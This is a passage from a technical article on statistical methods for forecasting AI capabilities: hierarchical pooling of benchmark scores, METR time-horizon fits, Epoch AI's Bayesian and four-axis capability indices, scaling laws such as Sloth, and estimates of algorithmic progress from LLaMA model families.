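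Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors alone to see whether the results are plausible. A forecaster with few groups can also repeat the fit with several priors and report how much the forecast changes. Another option is to base the prior for variation between groups on data from similar problems. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* does this for METR's randomised trial of the effect of AI tools, taking its prior for between-study variation from 276 medical meta-analyses and six others. AI forecasters have no comparable archive of past groups of benchmarks, so they would have to judge which older groups resemble the new one.

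### Evaluations with fewer than 20 data points

Pooling can also improve the individual scores that make up a series. This matters most for agent benchmarks, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because conventional t-tests need about 20 to 30 in each group.

Suppose an AI model solves a task in all ten attempts. Its observed success rate is 100%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might still fail occasionally. If its results on similar tasks suggest a success rate of 70%, and this information counts as much as five more attempts, the pooled success rate is (10 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), or 90%. With 100 successes in 100 attempts, it would be 98.6%.

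Results like these are common. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, reports that the AI models solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary, fitted these results better than a binomial model, which treats the attempts as independent draws with a fixed rate.

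Pooling changes little when data are plentiful. For the coding questions in Luettgau and colleagues' study, a conventional 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and their Bayesian interval runs from 44% to 49%. They say that conventional standard errors for coding and reasoning are much narrower than their Bayesian intervals, but this compares a single standard error with a 95% interval. The overall score does change. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions, while the hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains. Which score is better depends on whether questions or domains should have equal weight.

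### One slope for all AI models

METR's standard method for time horizons does no pooling across AI models. The curve for AI model a is

P(success) = σ(β_a(ln h_a − ln t))

Here t is the time that skilled people need for a task, h_a is the 50% time horizon, and β_a is the slope. The 80% time horizon is h_a × (1/4)^(1/β_a). The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon when the slope is 0.6, and about a fifth when it is 0.84.

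METR chooses the values of h_a and β_a that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In early 2026 it had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempted each task eight times. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. One AI model's results don't affect the estimates for another.

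In March 2026 METR explained a mistake in its earlier calculations. It had penalized squared slopes, a form of shrinkage that pulled every slope towards zero. Zero made no sense as a target for slopes, and the resulting curves were too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

METR then tried pulling the slopes towards their average. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so METR included the limiting case, in which all AI models share one slope. In the two-level model, this corresponds to setting τ to zero for the slopes, while each AI model keeps its own time horizon.

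METR compared the shared slope with about a dozen alternatives, including other curve shapes and a simple rolling average. For each AI model and task family, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, then predicted those attempts. Leaving out whole families kept close variants of the test tasks out of the fit. The shared slope predicted best on both measures of accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian had also found that a shared slope did better, so the result does not depend on one way of splitting the data.

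The choice between a separate slope for each model and a shared slope matters most for strong AI models, because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where their success rate falls. For Claude Opus 4.6, switching to the shared slope lowers the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to a little over 8 hours and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95 minutes.

When each AI model has its own slope, occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort its estimated horizon. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, and for a strong AI model a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. A shared slope limits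 the distortion because no single AI model's failures determine it.

The shared slope also makes the horizon less sensitive to errors in task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of the true task length. Correcting for noise in the lengths lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% when the model has its own slope and by 6% when it has the shared slope. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain.

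METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, and pooling does not reduce it. This choice often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Because all the AI models attempt the same tasks, an unrepresentative set can distort all their horizons together. Pooling also does not settle the shape of the trend over time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, four different curves fit the data equally well.

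### Pooled slopes in the Bayesian ECI

The current ECI pools the slopes of benchmarks instead of those of AI models. According to his Epoch AI staff page, Alexander Barry is the statistician who leads work on the index, and he developed the Bayesian version that replaced the old one in November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models.

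The logarithms of the slopes come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ_α. The fit estimates τ_α, using a prior with a median of 0.5. At that value, 95% of benchmarks have slopes between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical slope. For a new benchmark with only very low scores, the slope estimate comes mostly from the other benchmarks. The fit treats the benchmarks' noise levels in the same way, so the noise estimate for a benchmark with few results also depends on the other benchmarks.

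The Bayesian version models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

A calculation for a single score shows why. With a noise level of 10 points, the best-fitting expected score is 98.8% for a recorded score of 99.9%, and 99.3% for a recorded score of 99.99%. On a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, that difference in expected scores corresponds to six ECI points. An AI model's other scores reduce the effect, but models with several perfect scores are often at the frontier.

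The index does not pool the capabilities of related AI models. If a new release has only four usable scores, its predecessor's high scores do not affect the estimate of its capability.

### Four skill axes and related releases

A four-axis version of the ECI, from September 2026, adds this information about related releases. It adapts an earlier form of Barry's model and includes human test-takers as well as AI models. Most people score near 100% on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single capability number cannot produce both rankings, so the model gives each test-taker four abilities:

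expected score = g_b + (1 − g_b)σ(λ_b1 θ_m1 + λ_b2 θ_m2 + λ_b3 θ_m3 + λ_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

The θ values are the abilities of test-taker m. The loadings λ, which are all positive, describe how much each ability matters for benchmark b. The term d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and g_b is the score from random guessing. Observed scores follow a beta distribution around the expected score, with a separate noise level for each benchmark.

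Because the abilities add up, a strong one can compensate for a weak one. The developers also tried a model in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

The test-takers include nine tiers of humans, from average people to committees of experts, and each reasoning-effort setting of an AI model counts as a separate test-taker. The available scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. For each test-taker, the fit estimates four abilities from an average of about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explain such sparse data equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs converged to two different sets of axes.

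The developers therefore added two priors. The first imposes a strict ordering on some human tiers. For example, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. This prior does not constrain the size of the gaps between tiers.

The second prior pools information along chains of releases, such as successive Claude Opus models. The expected improvement from one release to the next is positive and grows with the time between them, but the data can outweigh this expectation. The prior also ties each effort setting to its release, but imposes no order among the settings because more reasoning can sometimes lower a score.

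The developers compared versions by how well each one predicted every score from all the others. They measured this by summing the log probability densities that a version gave to the left-out scores.

| Version | Sets of axes found | Predictive score relative to final version (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 (33) |
| Three axes, both priors | 2 | −191 (14) |
| Four axes, no added priors | 2 | −107 (18) |
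| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | −109 (17) |
| Four axes, both priors (final version) | 1 | 0 |

The human ordering did not improve the predictions, so almost all of the gain of 107 comes from adding the release chains. This is good evidence that the scores of related AI models help predict each other's missing scores. The much larger gain over one axis is harder to interpret, because the comparison includes human test-takers and the benchmarks that people find easy, which a single axis cannot handle. The test also lets later releases help predict earlier ones' scores, which a forecaster could not do.

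The developers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on them:

- Fluid Intelligence: abstract puzzles, including both versions of ARC-AGI
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of knowledge about biology and chemistry
- Agentic Capabilities: long tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- Legacy QA: older question-answering benchmarks, mostly saturated

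To forecast, the developers drew thousands of plausible sets of model abilities from the fit. In each set, they tracked the highest ability reached so far on an axis and extended that record at the rate it had risen over a window of one and a half years. They left out the Legacy QA axis because no frontier model had been tested on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly.

On Fluid Intelligence, the main forecast has AI reaching the level of domain experts by spring 2027 and passing the top human performers by mid-2028. On Agentic Capabilities, AI reached the level of skilled generalists around the end of August 2026 and is forecast to pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. On Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, AI had already passed every human tier, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95. The developers say this reflects AI models' broad recall of facts more than their ability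 to do research.

These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four found the same axes but placed the human tiers an average of 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence. These four runs imply that AI will soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks but is still below the average person on abstract puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well.

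When runs cannot move between solutions, the number that end up in each one depends partly on where they started, so a majority of runs does not show that one solution is more probable. A forecast should include both solutions, or use better human data to rule one out. The agentic data are especially sparse. The only human result for operating a computer is a score of 72.4% on OSWorld, by people unfamiliar with the software. The experts' position on that axis therefore depends heavily on the ordering prior, which does not determine the size of the gap.

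The stated 95% intervals for some crossing dates are already wide, extending as far as 2035 in the six main runs. In the other four, the intervals are fairly narrow for Fluid Intelligence but extremely wide elsewhere.

The developers also checked calibration by recording where each observed score fell in its predictive distribution. For a calibrated model, a histogram of these positions is flat. Here it bulged in the middle because too many scores fell near the centre of their distributions, which means the predictive intervals were too wide.

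This result is weak evidence about whether the crossing dates are well calibrated, because the scores in the histogram were also used to fit the model. Suppose an analyst fits an average to six scores and calculates 80% intervals that would be exactly right for new scores. Those intervals would contain, on average, about 87% of the original six. Intervals can therefore look too wide for past scores and still be too narrow for future ones, especially if the trend changes. The developers list a test on older data as future work.

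### Benchmarks that do not belong to the group

The first benchmark in the shrinkage example had an estimated growth rate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.6, and pooling moved the estimate to 1.2. If the true rate is 2.0, perhaps because the benchmark tests a skill that developers have just begun to train, pooling makes the forecast worse. Over repeated measurements, the pooled estimate would average 1.2 with a typical error of 0.81, compared with 0.6 for the benchmark's own estimate. The pooled estimate's 80% interval would contain the true rate less than once in 10,000 repetitions.

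Given μ and τ, pooling reduces the expected squared error if and only if the true growth rate is within √(2τ² + s_j²) of μ. For this benchmark the limit is 0.73, so pooling would help at a true rate of 1.6 but not at 2.0.

A forecaster can look for benchmarks that don't fit the group by dividing the distance between b̂_j and μ by its expected standard deviation, √(τ² + s_j²). The benchmark with a standard error of 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations from μ, a clear sign of a misfit. The one with a standard error of 0.6 is only 1.5 away, which is unremarkable. This check is therefore least likely to detect a misfit among sparse benchmarks, whose estimates are pulled most strongly toward μ.

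One remedy is to divide the benchmarks into subgroups, each with its own mean. If agent benchmarks have an average growth rate of 1.9 and the same τ of 0.3, the pooled estimate for the sparse benchmark becomes 1.92 instead of 1.2. However, each subgroup has less data. Three agent benchmarks would provide little information about their mean or spread, so it may be better to add a third level, at which the subgroup means come from a shared distribution.

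The domain-specific versions of the ECI show that subgroups can matter. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI. The six-point gap between the two domains equals about five months of frontier progress. For these scores, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit, re-estimates only the capabilities, and requires at least two benchmarks per domain. Domain scores are not pulled towards the AI model's general score, so a score based on two benchmarks can be noisy. A hierarchical version could shrink it towards the general score and let it move away as more results arrive.

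The general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so dividing the existing data into subgroups would not have helped for that domain. Epoch AI instead added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted the whole index before calculating the domain scores.

A second remedy is to use a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, which gives more probability to extreme values than the normal distribution does. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.3, it raises the pooled estimate for the well-measured benchmark from 1.9 to 1.97, which almost removes the effect of pooling. The estimate for the sparse benchmark rises only from 1.2 to 1.3. Heavy tails do little to reduce the effect of pooling on an unusual benchmark until it has enough data to show that it is unusual.

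Covariates, which are known properties of a benchmark such as whether it tests agents or when it came out, can help earlier, even before the benchmark has any data. The shared mean μ becomes μ + γx_j, where x_j is the property and γ is its estimated effect, and τ measures only the differences that the property does not explain. Suppose agent benchmarks grow 0.8 faster than others, and including this covariate reduces τ to 0.2. An agent benchmark with no data would then have a forecast growth rate of 1.8 instead of 1.0. The sparse benchmark's pooled estimate would be 1.82, even though the weight on its own estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

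Subgroups and covariates can both lead to overfitting. With a few dozen benchmarks and many possible properties, some property will match the unusual growth rates by chance. A forecaster who chooses it after seeing those rates will get a small τ and intervals that are too narrow. Choosing the properties in advance avoids this, and predicting whole benchmarks left out of the fit can show whether the covariates help. The time between releases in the four-axis index is a covariate of AI models rather than benchmarks. Scaling laws with a separate intercept for each model family use family membership in a similar way.

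## Model families and training compute as predictors

A scaling law is an equation that predicts an AI model's performance from the resources used to train it. The usual inputs are the model's size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train.

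Training compute is an attractive input for a forecast because it has grown steadily for years and developers plan part of it in advance. It may also explain capability better than release date does. Two models released in the same month can differ a hundredfold in compute, but a forecast based only on release dates would predict the same capability for both.

### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020 (90% interval of 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

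A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so part of the future growth in computing capacity is visible early. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, about 2.5 times that of the largest known data centre in November 2026. But a developer can decide late how to divide its chips between training, research and serving users.

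The past growth rate also partly reflects increases in the length of training runs, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6). For the 19 models with a known training duration, it also calculates how much compute each would have used in a one-year run. That amount grew by a factor of 3.2 a year (2.3 to 4.3), so longer runs account for a factor of about 1.5 a year. Run length has an economic limit because, past some point, a developer gains more by waiting for better chips and algorithms than by training longer.

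Chip production also constrains the growth of training compute. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI says the top developers may capture a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, the growth of their compute would depend more directly on total chip production.

### One law for all families, or one for each

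The simplest scaling law for benchmarks uses the same curve for every model family:

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j)σ(a_j + b_j ln c)

Here c is training compute, γ_j is the score from random guessing on benchmark j, and a_j and b_j are the intercept and slope for that benchmark. David Owen's 2024 scaling laws take essentially this form. The law predicts a score for any model whose compute is known, but it predicts the same score for two models with equal compute, even if one had much better training data.

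The opposite approach gives every family its own intercept and slope on every benchmark. A family usually has only a few models, so these estimates are very noisy. Suppose a family has one model with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, trained on the same data, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.1 in log-odds. A line through the two points predicts the score of a 70-billion-parameter model with a standard error of 0.52. If the slope is already known from other families, the 8-billion model alone gives a prediction with a standard error of 0.1.

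Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto use observational scaling laws, which rely on existing models instead of new training experiments. They apply principal component analysis to standard benchmark scores, which gives each AI model a few capability numbers. Within a model family, these numbers rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. A second curve relates them to performance on a new task, such as writing code. But a forecaster needs a model's standard benchmark scores to predict how it will do on that task, so the model must already exist.

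### How Sloth combines the two

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict the scores of models that nobody has trained yet. Their law assumes that a few latent skills determine the scores on all the benchmarks. For a model from family i with s parameters and t training tokens, skill k is

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 ln s + β_k2 ln t + β_k3 (ln s)(ln t)

The intercept α_ik describes how efficiently the family turns resources into that skill, and it absorbs everything else the family has in common, such as data quality and later fine-tuning. The slopes β are the same for all families. The last term lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it has. The skills then determine the expected score on benchmark j:

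score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j)σ(λ_j1 θ_i1 + … + λ_jd θ_id + b_j)

The equation has the same form as the four-axis ECI's, with loadings λ for d skills, and b_j is higher for easier benchmarks. One model is enough to estimate a family's intercepts, because the slopes, loadings and benchmark terms are estimated from all the families together.

In a hypothetical example, a four-option multiple-choice benchmark depends on one skill with a loading of 1, the slope on ln s is 0.5, and all models have the same number of training tokens. One family's 8-billion-parameter model scores 55%. Correcting for guessing gives (55 − 25)/75, or 40%, which is −0.41 in log-odds. Increasing the size to 70 billion parameters adds 0.5 × ln(70/8), or 1.08, to the log-odds, so the predicted score is 75%. If another family's 8-billion-parameter model scores 65%, the predicted score for its 70-billion-parameter model is 83%.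 A single law for all families would predict the same score for both 70-billion-parameter models.

Sloth also has fewer parameters than a law with a separate intercept for every combination of family and benchmark. With 12 benchmarks, each extra family adds 12 parameters to that law but only three to a version of Sloth with three skills. A more flexible version of Sloth replaces the fixed logistic curve with a rising curve that a small neural network learns for each benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that these learned curves may not give sensible predictions for models very different from those in the data.

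The three skills are named after the benchmarks with the highest loadings: reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions greatly increased the instruction-following skill, much more than differences in size and data did. The names are partly a matter of choice, because the skills can be rotated without changing any predicted score. They also depend on the number of skills, since a fit with only two skills mixes instruction following with other abilities.

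### Errors on held-out models

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of open models. Their data covered 30 families, or 53 if base models and their instruction-tuned versions are counted separately. From each test family, they included only the smallest model in the fit, then predicted the scores of the larger ones. When the test family consisted of base models, they also left the instruction-tuned versions out of the fit, and vice versa. Sloth's errors were often lower than those of the simpler laws, and the overall results were similar when the fit included two models from the test family instead of one.

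The test covers predicting larger models from smaller ones in the same family. It is not a backtest, because the fit could include families released after the test family.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares its own new framework with Sloth and Sloth's competitors on six held-out models. The table shows the mean absolute error across all 12 benchmarks, in percentage points.

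| Scaling law | Error (standard error) |
|---|---|
| One law for all families, compute only | 14.2 (1.3) |
| One law for all families, size and tokens | 11.0 (1.0) |
| Family intercepts, compute only | 4.8 (0.5) |
| Family intercepts, size and tokens | 6.1 (0.7) |
| Sloth, fixed curve, three skills | 7.6 (0.9) |
| Sloth, learned curves, three skills | 5.9 (0.8) |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | 7.1 (0.7) |

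Giving each model family its own intercept reduced the error of the compute-only law by two-thirds. The improvement was small on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense, where one law for all families was already within 3 points on average. On BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles, the error fell from 23.7 points to 6.2.

The latent skills did not improve on the compute-only law with family intercepts. Sloth's best result matched that law's within uncertainty, but its error depended on the number of skills. With learned curves, the error was 11.7 points for two skills, 5.9 for three and 8.3 for four. The advantage of latent skills in this test is therefore that they are easier to interpret. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from sharing slopes across families while giving each family its own intercept.

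Cai and colleagues say they excluded the test models' families from the fit for this comparison. But estimating a family intercept requires at least one score from the family, so smaller models from those families probably contributed in some way. With only six test models, the exact ranking of the better laws is uncertain.

### Prediction intervals for larger relatives

Sloth predicts a single score, whereas Cai and colleagues estimate a full predictive distribution. They partially pool the family intercepts, treating them as draws from a shared normal distribution with a mean of zero. As in the four-axis ECI, they model observed scores with a beta distribution that has a separate noise level for each benchmark. To give the skills a fixed meaning, they assign one benchmark to each of four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. Their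 data include 285 AI models from 170 families, an average of 1.7 models per family.

The interval for an untested model comes from a three-step simulation. The first draws a plausible set of slopes, loadings and other shared parameters. The second draws the family's intercepts from their posterior distribution, given the scores of the models already tested. The third calculates the expected score and draws an observed score from the beta distribution around it. After many repetitions, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated scores.

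Cai and colleagues made such intervals for six models, including Qwen 2 72B and LLaMA 3 70B, using data that included smaller models from the same families. They report that "nearly all" the intervals contained the observed score but don't give a coverage rate. Six models and 12 benchmarks make 72 intervals, of which about four should miss if coverage is exactly 95%. "Nearly all" could therefore mean that the intervals are well calibrated or that they are too wide. Each model's 12 scores also share the error in its family's intercepts, so the test contains far fewer than 72 independent outcomes.

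The test may also have been easier than a real forecast. The dataset contains several fine-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 70B, which count as separate families. If the fit included these versions, it used information about how models of that size perform that a forecaster would not have had before LLaMA 3 70B was released.

Cai and colleagues measured coverage only for the framework's parameters, in 200 datasets simulated from the framework itself. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true slopes 91% to 100% of the time, but coverage was as low as 72% for some loadings. For one benchmark intercept, it fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. More data should bring coverage closer to 95%, so this drop may mean that the fitting procedure has a small bias that remains as the intervals narrow.

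This problem may have little effect on the prediction intervals, because their width comes mostly from the spread of scores around the expected value, not from errors in the parameters. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, on which scores do not rise cleanly with model size.

The two frameworks also disagree about which resource matters for which skill. With a budget of 3.3 × 10^22 operations, Sloth's best model for knowledge, the skill measured by HellaSwag, has 0.4 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. With about half that budget, Cai and colleagues' best model for the HellaSwag skill has 18 billion parameters and is trained on 0.15 trillion tokens. The first token count is the largest its analysis allowed, and the second is the smallest. The leaderboard data therefore seem too weak to separate the effect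 of model size from that of training data. This matters for a forecast if developers change the balance between the two.

### Families that do not exist yet

Predicting a 70-billion-parameter model's performance from its 8-billion-parameter relative is close to interpolation. The new model is larger than its tested relatives, but other families include models of its size, and its own family's efficiency is already known. A forecast for 2028 usually concerns a family that does not exist yet, so the forecaster must also predict its efficiency.

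The framework of Cai and colleagues draws the intercepts for a family with no scores from the shared distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1 for each skill. On a benchmark with a loading of 1 and no guessing, a predicted score of 75% then has a one-standard-deviation range of 52% to 89%. The laws without family intercepts also suggest that such families are hard to predict. Their errors were two to three times as large as those of the compute-only law with family intercepts, even though the test families were no newer than some of the families in the fit.

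The shared distribution also has the same mean at every date, so it treats future families as exchangeable with past ones. This is a poor assumption if training methods improve, so a forecast for frontier models needs an estimate of how family efficiency changes over time. Such a forecast can also require a large extrapolation in compute. Grok 4's estimated compute is about 80 times that of LLaMA 3 70B, one of the largest models in the Sloth data.

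### Algorithmic progress from three LLaMA families

Ho and colleagues provide such an estimate on their common capability scale. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k describes how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

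Fitting one line to all models would not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because both have improved at the same time. Each year, frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units and compute has grown fivefold, so a line through frontier models alone would have a slope of about 0.55/ln 5, or 0.34. That slope would be correct only if all the progress came from compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families whose models share a training recipe, so that differences in algorithms could not affect the slope. They had enough data for only three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models and all from Meta.

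The average k was 0.168, half the slope of the line through the frontier. With this k, b rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year. The analysis excludes distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model, because their final training run accounts for only part of the compute behind them.

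The next table shows the results for each family. The last three columns give the growth in frontier capability, k ln g + Δb, for different yearly growth factors g in training compute.

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) | Growth if g = 5 | Growth if g = 2.5 | Growth if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
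| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The savings range from almost nothing to a factor of 50. The central forecasts still barely differ if compute keeps growing fivefold, because a smaller k means that algorithms account for more of the same past progress. They differ more if compute growth changes. With fivefold growth, gaining 1.65 units, the amount the frontier trend adds in three years, would take about 2.8 years using the estimates from any of the three families. If compute stopped growing, it would take 4.1 years with the LLaMA 3.1 estimates and 6.3 years with the LLaMA 2 estimates.

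A forecaster therefore has to pair each k with its own saving. For example, combining the 20-fold saving from LLaMA 3.1 with the average k of 0.168 gives a growth rate of 0.168 × ln(5 × 20), or 0.77 units a year, which is 40% above the observed trend.

Pairing the values removes only part of the uncertainty, because the trend in b is poorly measured. With the k from LLaMA 2, the 95% interval for Δb runs from 0.05 to 0.47 units a year. Under fivefold compute growth, a gain of 1.65 units would take between 2.1 and 4.4 years.

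Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 had such a low k. They are suspicious of the value but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their equation assumes that better algorithms save the same share of compute at every scale. If new methods help more at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, k changes over time, and a slope estimated from small models of an older family will understate the effect of compute at the frontier.

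### When future compute must be forecast

The errors so far assume that future compute is known. In practice, a compute-based forecast has to predict compute, convert it into capability, and often convert capability into a benchmark score or time horizon. Each step adds its own error. Over h years, the expected rise in capability is

h(k ln g + Δb)

With the average k, the 90% interval of 4 to 6 for g adds little uncertainty. Compute would grow by a factor of 64 to 216 over three years, but this range shifts capability by only about 0.1 units either side of the central forecast, or two months of frontier progress. If compute growth fell to 2.5 times a year, in line with current chip sales, capability after three years would be 0.35 units lower, a delay of almost eight months. Algorithmic progress is more uncertain still, as the interval for Δb from LLaMA 2 spans 1.26 units over three years,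 or more than two years of frontier progress.

The interval for past compute growth is therefore a poor guide to the error of the whole forecast. A better method is to simulate the complete chain many times, drawing k and Δb together and allowing for a possible slowdown in compute growth. Some inputs are linked. For example, a slowdown in chip production would reduce both training compute and the compute researchers have for experiments on new algorithms.

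A related projection by Epoch AI estimates how many AI models will exceed 10^26 operations of training compute, based on the price-performance of chips, the length of training runs and the division of compute between models. Its 80% intervals reflect uncertainty in those inputs, but separate conservative and aggressive scenarios cover other assumptions, so the interval around the central scenario understates the range of outcomes.

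### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Since September 2024, much of the progress at the frontier has come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute has grown at a single rate of 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 20 ECI points on the recent frontier and about 9 for non-reasoning models. A law fitted only to non-reasoning models would have predicted less than half of the recent pace.

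Faster growth in training compute does not seem to explain more recent gains either. According to a Globaia summary, METR ruled it out as a cause in its October 2026 estimate of how much AI progress had sped up.

The product 6st includes only the compute used to train on text, so Sloth's family intercept absorbs the effect of reinforcement learning. This works if all models in a family receive similar amounts of reinforcement learning. If the developer gives the largest model far more, an intercept estimated from a smaller model in the family will be wrong for the largest one.

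A scaling law based on total compute can miss the effects of scaling up reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on earlier training, then raises that amount a hundredfold while everything else stays the same. Total compute only roughly doubles, so with a k of 0.168, the law predicts a gain of 0.12 units. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, it can no longer grow much faster than total compute, so any gains that depended on its rapid growth may slow. A scaling law needs a separate input for reinforcement learning to represent either the rapid growth or the later slowdown, and developers rarely publish the figures.

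Inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, adds another input. It is not a fixed property of the model, because the same model can produce a short answer, a long one or many attempts. Maia Polo and colleagues tested whether Sloth could predict the effect of repeated attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems. They left out the largest models from three families (LLaMA 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia) and used seven smaller models to estimate how the chance of solving each problem depends on the latent skills. From the predicted skills of the three large models, they calculated each one's chance p_j of solving problem j in one attempt. The predicted share of problems solved at least once in n attempts is the average of

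1 − (1 − p_j)^n

The predictions followed the observed improvement closely for all three models. The calculation requires the probability of solving each problem, not only the average score. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, it will solve 99% of them at least once in 100 attempts. If it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average score is also 5%, but it will solve only half of them in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only when someone can recognise a correct answer. The experiment did not cover extra compute used within a single attempt, which is how reasoning models use most of theirs.

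## Global forecasting models and deep models with local probabilistic parts

Scaling laws such as Sloth share slopes across model families, but researchers choose most of the equation in advance. A global forecasting model instead learns the forecasting function from all the series together. People forecasting AI capabilities would have to train one on tens of short series, rather than the thousands of long ones a retailer has.

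### A global model can match any set of local forecasts

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a global model is no more restrictive than a set of local models, even though it uses the same function for every series. For any set of series and any local method, there is a single function that produces exactly the same forecasts, even if the series have nothing in common.

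The proof treats that function as a lookup table. Suppose a local method produces one forecast for each of 40 benchmarks. The function can map each benchmark's history to the forecast for that benchmark. This works even if two histories are identical, because the local method uses only the history and so gives both the same forecast.

In ordinary regression, one function cannot correctly predict sales of both ice cream and umbrellas on a hot day from the temperature alone. Adding each product's own past sales to the input removes this problem.

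The equivalence can also fail when the forecasting functions use only recent values. Suppose the record on each of two benchmarks was 40% and then 50% at the last two releases, but one had climbed from 5% in three months and the other had stayed near 40% for two years. A local method fits its parameters to each full history, so it can forecast faster growth for the first benchmark. A global function that takes only the last two scores must give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need more past values as input than local ones.

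The proof shows only that a suitable function exists. A lookup table is useless for a history that isn't in it, so a forecaster still has to find a function that works on new data.

### Why local complexity grows with the number of series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compare the two approaches with a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the average error is likely to be on new data than on the data used for fitting. Suppose there are K series, each worth N independent observations, and every error lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

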